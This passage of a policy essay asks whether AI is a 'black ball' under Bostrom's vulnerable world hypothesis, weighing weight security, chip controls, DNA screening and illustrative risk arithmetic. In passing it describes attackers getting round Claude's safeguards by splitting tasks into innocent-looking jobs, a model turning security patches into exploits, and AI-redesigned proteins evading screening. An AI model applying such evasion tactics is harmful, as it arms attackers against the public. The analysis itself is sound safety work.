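A company that restricts access to a model could lose control of it if someone stole the weights. There seems to be no public report of anyone stealing the weights of a leading company's best model, though a successful spy would be unlikely to disclose it. The nearest precedent is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta offered it to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people kept sharing copies.

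*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal model weights and concludes that companies could not yet protect them from the most capable states. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret for its own use, but a thief who published it would give the capability to anyone able to run it.

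### Guarding the model

If AI is the weapon, the natural policy is to stop it from spreading. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (a technology executive) propose that governments keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as they restrict nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Under one proposed plan, governments would license exports of the most advanced AI chips and track where they are, as they do with fissile material. The chips could also check their own location and stop working if smugglers moved them. AI companies would protect their models' weights from theft, train the models to refuse dangerous requests, filter users' requests and verify users' identities.

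The focus on chips partly addresses the worry that computers are as common as glass and batteries, because most computers can't run the best models at a useful speed. Only a few companies can make the chips needed, and a terrorist group couldn't. In this respect, AI is more like a real nuclear bomb than the easily made one Bostrom imagines.

But the comparison with uranium gets weaker over time. A bomb needs about as much uranium now as it did decades ago, while the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Using a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one, and people can rent those chips by the hour. Controlling chips therefore does more to slow the development of the next generation of models than to keep attackers from using existing ones.

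The plan also needs nearly every capable developer to take part. Suppose ten developers can build a dangerous model and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping its weights private. The chance that all ten do is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. With open-weight models from several companies only months behind, governments would have to persuade or compel developers in both China and the United States. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined it. (Mozilla campaigns for open software.)

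### Guarding everything else

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse usually belong outside the model. In their example, a model that writes a persuasive email can't detect whether it is meant for customers or phishing victims, because nothing in the text reveals its purpose. Email filters and web browsers have more of the context, so they are better placed to stop the fraud.

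Amodei (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that whether people can use an AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Safeguards do make misuse harder, but the Chinese spies who misused Claude in 2025 got around its training by splitting their attacks into innocent-looking jobs, the weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

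They also object to nonproliferation itself, because they think it would be very hard to enforce and would leave the world dependent on a few companies' models. A flaw in one of those models could then affect everyone who used it. They would rather make society resilient enough to cope when attackers do get capable AI.

Companies that make DNA to order are the obvious checkpoint for biological weapons. They can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and investigate the customer if there is a match. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, do this voluntarily and say they together have about 80% of the market.

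At the start of 2026, American companies could still legally sell synthetic DNA without screening orders. Britain had only voluntary guidance on screening, and the European Commission had just proposed making it compulsory. A 2024 American framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

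The practice has gaps too. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had filled their disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus.

Screening can improve, however. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins that were most likely to work. People could still avoid the companies' screening by printing DNA on laboratory machines, unless manufacturers build screening into the machines.

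In software, the equivalent of screening is to repair flaws before attackers use them. Open-weight models have left less time to do this. Mozilla publishes repairs to its Firefox browser before it sends the update to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used this delay by working out the flaw from the published repair and writing an attack. A user could lose files and saved passwords just by loading a malicious web page.

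The attack needed about $1,000 of computing and worked on six recent versions of Firefox. Even a careful user couldn't have prevented it, because there was no update to install yet. Mozilla can remedy this by shortening the delay before it releases an update, which doesn't require anyone's agreement about AI. But every other software maker with the same problem has to do the same.

### What if a government guards the wrong thing?

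If the real danger is that AI helps people use other weapons, a government that guards an AI model can deny attackers the help it would have given. But guarding models can't make anyone safer than they were before AI existed. An attacker still has textbooks, the internet and last year's open-weight models, and the companies that sell DNA are no more careful than they were.

The invented example of a novice who must pass five stages shows how the two kinds of control combine. AI made success 27 times as likely, and DNA screening made it a tenth as likely. The novice's chances are then:

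| | Without screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 1 in 206 | 1 in 2,060 |
| Without AI | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 56,000 |

Withholding the AI helps more than screening in this example, but only because the example assumes AI has a large effect. If AI only doubled the chance of success, screening would help more. In both cases, each control multiplies the benefit of the other.

Government controls on materials, such as DNA screening, don't help if the real danger is an AI agent that attacks computers directly. Repairing software flaws would help, because the agent needs one to get in, whoever or whatever is directing it.

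Guarding the model is attractive mainly because one control covers many technologies. Suppose six dangerous technologies each need their own control, and each control has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all six hold is $0.9^6$, or about 53%. An equally reliable control on the model would have a 90% chance of denying AI's help with all six, but if it failed, it would fail for all six. The 90% figure is also optimistic, because a control on the model lasts only until somebody publishes an equally good one.

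The two approaches also differ in how easily people can correct a mistake. Copying weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy can run it repeatedly offline, where the developer can't see it, update it or switch it off. A law against possessing the weights might deter a business, but not Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered for it themselves.

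Materials are different because most new attackers have to obtain them. The European Union restricted public sales of several chemicals used in homemade explosives in 2014, then tightened the rules in 2021. The new rules couldn't remove chemicals people already had, but they applied to anyone who tried to buy them afterwards. Similarly, better DNA screening applies to every later order, including orders from people whose AI advice came from an old model. These controls work only if the weapon needs something that sellers can monitor.

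A developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can withhold the weights now and publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. It therefore has good reason to test the model thoroughly first. But waiting deprives researchers and small security teams of a useful tool, and it protects people only while the model is better than those attackers can already download. Withholding a new model no more capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, would keep very little from an attacker.

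## What counts as drawing a black ball under each reading?

In Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, people eventually attain "a set of capabilities" that makes devastation extremely likely. But he attributes a Type-1 vulnerability, where destruction has become too easy, to "some technology". The difference doesn't matter for bombs made of glass and batteries, because a single discovery is enough, but it does for AI. AI is a black ball by itself if it is the weapon, but only in combination with another technology if it makes other weapons easier to use.

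Nielsen also thinks in terms of sets, because how destructive a technology is depends on what else exists. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, building codes and materials that don't burn. Whether a virus can start a pandemic depends partly on what people's immune systems can already recognize. Smallpox, for example, has become more dangerous without any new invention, because most countries stopped vaccinating against it in the 1970s and early 1980s.

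### Dating the draw when AI is the weapon

Suppose a company trains an AI model that almost anyone could use to cause mass harm with only a computer and a network connection. The company finishes training the model in March, lets a few customers use it in June and publishes its weights in November. When did the company draw the black ball?

In the easy nukes scenario, Bostrom starts the period of vulnerability when someone discovers the easy method, which suggests March. But in March only the company's staff and anyone who stole the model could use it. Bostrom also expects that some black balls will be hard to use at first, and that it may take several years before an average person can use them. So it seems best to say that the company draws the ball in March and that the danger grows as more people get access. After November, nobody can restrict access.

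The company could delete the model in April, but other developers would know such a model was possible, and many use similar methods. Bostrom points out that spies helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb, but that the Soviets would have succeeded within another year or two without them. In his more realistic version of the urn, a crowd of "scuffling prospectors" reaches in, so if one lets go of a ball, another will probably pull it out.

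A model can also become more dangerous after training. Anterola and colleagues report that models get further through The Last Ones, the British AI Security Institute's simulated company network, when they can process more text. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A model that fails today might succeed for someone with a bigger budget, or for many people once computing gets cheaper.

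Anterola and colleagues propose a tripwire that would still fix a date. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completed the whole simulated attack at least one time in an agreed number of attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. No model released before 2026 did this. Breaking into a small, undefended network is nowhere near devastating civilization, but a harder test of the same kind could show when models cross a more serious threshold.

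### How an old ball can darken

In 2002, researchers announced that they had built live poliovirus from made-to-order pieces of DNA. They had drawn a grey ball, because the work required experts. If AI one day lets almost anyone do the same with a far deadlier virus, the danger will begin then, even though the basic method is decades older.

It isn't obvious which technology to call the black ball in that case. In the 1980s the United States made artillery shells that kept two chemicals apart until firing, when they mixed to form the nerve agent sarin. Neither chemical was sarin, so there is no good answer to which one was the weapon. The same could be true of AI and virus-building.

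The ball turns black when the last important barrier is removed, and AI may not be what removes it. For nuclear weapons, the remaining barrier is the shortage of fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply. Bostrom suggests discouraging research on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that might need less energy and a smaller plant. Perfecting this method would make the nuclear ball just as dark whether AI or human engineers did it, but AI would be responsible only in the first case.

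It may also be hard to tell when a barrier has fallen. Anterola and colleagues could not propose a usable tripwire for biology, because no existing test is standardized, still hard enough for the best models and broad enough to cover a whole attack. They say a tripwire would require good evidence that AI makes people more likely to succeed at getting materials, preparing the agent or releasing it. Further improvement in planning wouldn't count, because models already score near the maximum on planning tests and the other stages still stop most people.

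Bostrom's amendments to the urn don't quite cover the threshold-lowering reading, in which drawing a new ball changes the shade of balls already drawn. He gives the balls textures that hint at their colour, joins some of them with elastic bands, and makes the urn long and narrow because some technologies have to come out before others. But each ball still keeps the colour it had in the urn.

### When AI speeds up the drawing

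The elastic bands fit a third possibility better, in which AI helps people discover destructive technologies that don't exist yet. The black ball is then the new technology, and discovering it counts as drawing the ball. *Dark Speculation* cites a 2022 report that MegaSyn, a model that designs molecules, produced toxic compounds including the nerve agent VX. This showed that the model could find a real weapon, but chemists had known about VX since the 1950s, so it wasn't evidence that the model had found a new one.

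Even if people would eventually have drawn a black ball without AI, faster discovery can raise the chance that they draw one before governments are ready. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one discovery in 10,000 is black, people make 100 discoveries a year, and governments need 30 years to build enough protection to survive a black one. People make 3,000 discoveries in that time, and the chance that at least one is black is about 26%. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, they make 30,000, and the chance rises to 95%. If AI also makes governments ten times as fast at building protection, the chance falls back to 26%, because people again make only 3,000 discoveries before the protection is ready.

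Nielsen thinks the best sceptical response to his fears is a related point, that societies usually deal with the problems of a new technology as they appear. They responded to the hole in the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol and to the spread of nuclear weapons with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He expects this to keep working for a while, but doubts that institutions can keep up with superintelligence. Even experts can misjudge a sudden change. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

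AI may well speed up work on vaccines and detectors as much as work on weapons, but it is much less likely to speed up treaties. Bostrom notes that both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

### How deadly does the partner technology have to be?

A rough calculation shows which partner technologies AI could turn into black balls. If one in a million of the world's 8.3 billion people would attack, there are 8,300 attackers. Suppose each tries once. In the invented five-stage example, the chance of success is 0.00018 without AI and 0.00486 with it, so about 1.5 attackers would succeed without AI and about 40 with it.

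Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the population is about 1.25 billion deaths. The 40 attacks expected with AI would reach that total if each killed about 31 million people, while the 1.5 expected without AI would reach it only if each killed about 830 million. This amount of uplift therefore matters to whether expected deaths reach the threshold only if a weapon kills between roughly 30 million and 830 million people per attack. Deaths from less lethal weapons would stay below the threshold even with AI, and more lethal weapons would already endanger the world without it.

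The edges of this band are less sharp than the averages suggest, because the number of successes depends on luck. If the attempts are independent, the chances of reaching 1.25 billion deaths are:

| Deaths per successful attack | Successes needed | Chance without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 125 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 30 million | 42 | almost 0 | 42% |
| 100 million | 13 | almost 0 | over 99% |
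| 500 million | 3 | 19% | over 99% |
| 1.5 billion | 1 | 78% | over 99% |

The width of the band depends only on the factor by which AI raises the chance of success. That factor is 27 in this example, so the top of the band is 27 times the bottom. If AI only doubled the chance of success, the band would run from about 415 million to 830 million deaths, and few weapons would fall inside it.

Bostrom suggests that if a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, it is about as likely to kill one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. If we spread the possibilities evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, a little over a third of such technologies fall inside the wider band, between 30 million and 830 million deaths, and about a quarter fall above it. Bostrom was guessing about technologies that are already easy to use, so we are using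 his guess for a purpose he didn't intend.

The calculation probably overstates the danger near the bottom of the band. Forty attacks wouldn't happen on the same day, and after two or three of them governments would take measures that nobody would accept now. Bostrom himself expects the loss of a few great cities to create strong public support for drastic surveillance. Governments would have no such chance to respond before a weapon killed a billion people at once.

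### Changing who has access and how strong the defences are

Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from a model by a number that depends on how its developer releases it. The number is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers and less than 1 if the developer restricts access. It can be more than 1 for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards and build the model into automated tools.

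The same idea works here if we vary the share of attackers who can get the AI. We can also add DNA screening that makes every attempt a tenth as likely to succeed:

| Situation | Expected successes | Deaths per attack needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, with screening | 0.15 | 8.3 billion |
| No AI | 1.5 | 830 million |
| AI for 1% of attackers | 1.9 | 660 million |
| AI for all attackers, with screening | 4.0 | 310 million |
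| AI for 10% of attackers | 5.4 | 230 million |
| AI for all attackers | 40 | 31 million |

In this table, it makes little difference if a small share of attackers get the AI. If 1% do, the deaths needed per attack fall only from 830 million to 660 million. But these percentages are shares of attackers, and a rule that keeps out 99% of the public might keep out a much smaller share of people who are determined to get in.

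Defences that work after the attack also count. If vaccines and quarantines save half of the people an attack would have killed, the weapon has to be twice as deadly to reach the threshold, so every figure in the last column doubles.

If AI is itself the weapon, whether it counts as a black ball depends on how much damage each attacker can do with AI alone. Even if all 8,300 attackers succeeded, each would have to kill about 150,000 people to reach Bostrom's death threshold. To reach his economic threshold instead, each would have to cause about $66 billion in losses, between six and seven times the damage from NotPetya, the costliest cyberattack on record.

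But one attacker might launch many attacks. Anterola and colleagues point out that once AI can run attacks by itself at machine speed, the number of attacks may depend on the AI's abilities rather than on the number of attackers. Bostrom notes that far more people are willing to hack than to use a nuclear weapon, so there would also be more attackers. If one person in 10,000 would hack, each of those 830,000 people would have to cause only about $660 million in losses. But most of the extra attackers would want money rather than devastation.

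### How long would civilization last?

The calculation so far has no dates in it. John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, adds time with a model that has only two quantities. $E$ is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilization, and $P$ is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. Sotos, a physician, assumes that they act independently and that the first attack is enough. The chance that civilization survives for $y$ years is then $(1-P)^{Ey}$, and for small $P$ the median survival time is about

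$$\frac{0.7}{E \times P}\ \text{years}.$$

About 180,000 people published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Sotos uses such counts to suggest how many people might be able to exploit some future discovery. If all 180,000 could end civilization, and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so each year, the median survival time would be about 39 years.

Someone counts towards $E$ only if they have what Sotos calls the "full stack", the ability to both get the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. He therefore puts $E$ at about two for nuclear weapons (the leaders of the United States and Russia), although many people know how a bomb works. On the threshold-lowering reading, AI raises $E$ only if it supplies the last thing someone lacks. On the weapon reading, everyone with access to the AI would count immediately. Sotos also allows for counting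 machines in $E$ if they could end civilization themselves.

His formula applies only to weapons at the top of the scale, where one success is enough. Suppose the 8,300 attackers spread their attempts evenly over 50 years. Without AI, the 1.5 expected successes come to about 0.03 a year, and civilization has a median of 23 years left. With AI, the 40 expected successes come to about 0.8 a year, and the median is about ten months. So although AI doesn't create the danger from these weapons, it could leave people far less time to deal with it.

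AI could also raise $P$ by giving the means of ending civilization to people who already want to end it. Sotos considers the extreme case of someone who acquires those means specifically to use them. For that person $P$ is 1, and one such person is enough to end civilization, however harmless everyone else is.

### Can a vulnerability close again?

The danger from a black ball can end, even though people can't put the ball back in the urn. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when people discover an easy means of destruction. It closes when protection becomes good and cheap enough, or when people lose the ability to make the weapon. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Losing the ability may not be enough if finished weapons remain, and downloaded AI models could similarly outlast the chip factories.

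An AI that attacks computers can become less dangerous without changing, as people repair the flaws it relies on. They would have to repair enough that it could no longer find a way in.

If the danger is that AI helps people use other weapons, a government could close one vulnerability and soon face the next. A vaccine against one engineered virus would make that virus a poor weapon, but the same AI might help someone with a different one. Sotos describes how short periods of vulnerability could join into a long one. If a million different attacks are possible and each takes a year to counter, the world could be vulnerable for a million years. An influenza genome has about 14,000 letters, and there are about 880 million ways to change two of them. Only a tiny fraction of these changes would produce a meaningfully different virus, but that could still be a large number of viruses.

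Sotos adds that after inventing a defence, people still have to manufacture and distribute it before the disease spreads too far. A defence that works on all respiratory viruses, such as clean indoor air, would avoid much of this problem because it doesn't depend on knowing which virus is coming.

### If AI counts, why not literacy?

If AI can be a black ball because it helps people use other technologies, electricity and literacy would seem to qualify too. Almost every modern weapon depends on electricity, and nearly everyone who has built one could read. Bostrom's definition of "technology" doesn't rule out literacy, because it includes ideas and ways of organizing people.

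The size of the effect doesn't exclude it either. In 1820 only about 12% of people could read. If that were still true, and only readers could follow the instructions, about 1,000 of the 8,300 attackers would be able to try. With AI, about five of them would succeed instead of 40. The spread of literacy therefore does nearly as much harm in this example as DNA screening does good. (The example is a little unfair to literacy, since people can now talk to a chatbot.)

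Unlike AI, electricity and widespread literacy have been present in most of the world for a long time without leading to devastation, so they are part of the background to which people add new technologies. A sensible test for a black ball is whether adding the new technology to everything already in place takes the world from probable survival to probable devastation. AI might do this in combination with some other technologies.

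Under this test, the black ball is whichever technology arrives last, which is somewhat arbitrary. If AI tutors come first and cheap DNA printers come ten years later, the printers are the black ball. If the order is reversed, it is AI. I don't think the test can avoid this, which is a good reason to prefer Bostrom's phrase "a set of capabilities" when several technologies do the damage together. Anyone who calls AI a black ball because it helps people use other weapons should also name those weapons.

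### Are small groups getting deadlier?

People often warn that guns, germs, planes and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias, 2018), the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are and found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

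This is good evidence against the claim that destruction has been getting steadily easier for centuries. It is weaker evidence about AI, because if large teams and high costs kept the worst weapons away from small groups, the record would stay flat until something removed those barriers. We can't tell from the older data whether AI will do that.

One of Hanson's readers objected to counting cost per death, because someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay what it cost to build. Likewise, someone who downloads an AI model pays nothing for its training.

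Hanson also worries that extreme but unlikely scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Some scenarios, such as a plague that anyone could make, are arguments for more government, while others, such as a world tyranny that nobody could overthrow, are arguments for less. Weighing them against each other is very hard. This seems a strong objection to building a surveillance state on the basis of a calculation like the one above, in which most of the numbers are invented. It is a much weaker objection to DNA screening, which costs little and would be useful even if no black ball exists.

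### Between a vulnerable world and a friendly one

Nielsen treats his Friendly World Hypothesis and Bostrom's hypothesis as ends of a range, with many positions in between. He deliberately didn't define his hypothesis as simply the denial of Bostrom's, because someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that civilization-ending capabilities will turn up would deny that they are sure to come, but would hardly call the world friendly.

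In the table of chances, for example, a weapon that kills 30 million people per attack has a 42% chance of causing devastation with AI. That is dangerously high, but it isn't "extremely likely", so the weapon doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability. A government that waited for a technology to meet the definition before acting would be taking an enormous risk.

Observation can't easily settle which world we live in. As Nielsen points out, the hypothesis is about all possible future technologies, and even a cheap invention that wiped us out wouldn't prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. He complains that many people assume the friendly view without arguing for it. The complaint is fair, though our long record of survival gives that view some support, of uncertain strength.

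### When the danger comes from a few powerful actors

Some dangers from AI belong under Type-2a, where a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have strong incentives to do so. The main difference from Type-1 is the actors' motives. Only someone with very unusual values would release a plague that kills billions, so a Type-1 danger depends on a great many people having the ability. In a Type-2a case, an ordinary leader might order a first strike out of fear that the enemy is about to do the same.

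Suppose ten governments each have an AI that could disable a rival's nuclear forces. If each has a one in a million chance of using it, the chance that at least one does is about one in 100,000. If fear of the others raises each government's chance to 10%, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is about 65%. The risk rises even though nobody new has gained the ability and no weapon has become easier to use.

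AI therefore belongs under Type-2a when only a few states or companies can use it to cause devastation, and ordinary motives such as security or profit push them to do so. Examples are a race to launch superintelligence before it is safe, and huge drone swarms that only states can afford. The same model could also belong under Type-2a at one time and Type-1 at another. While one government holds the weights, the danger comes from that government's incentives and its rivals' fears. If someone publishes the weights, the apocalyptic residual can use the model too.

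The remedies also differ. Making people more peaceful would do little about Type-1 dangers, but Bostrom thinks it could help a lot with Type-2a, where there may be only two or three governments to persuade. The "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming, he writes, if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Better policing does little to stop an attack the government itself has ordered.
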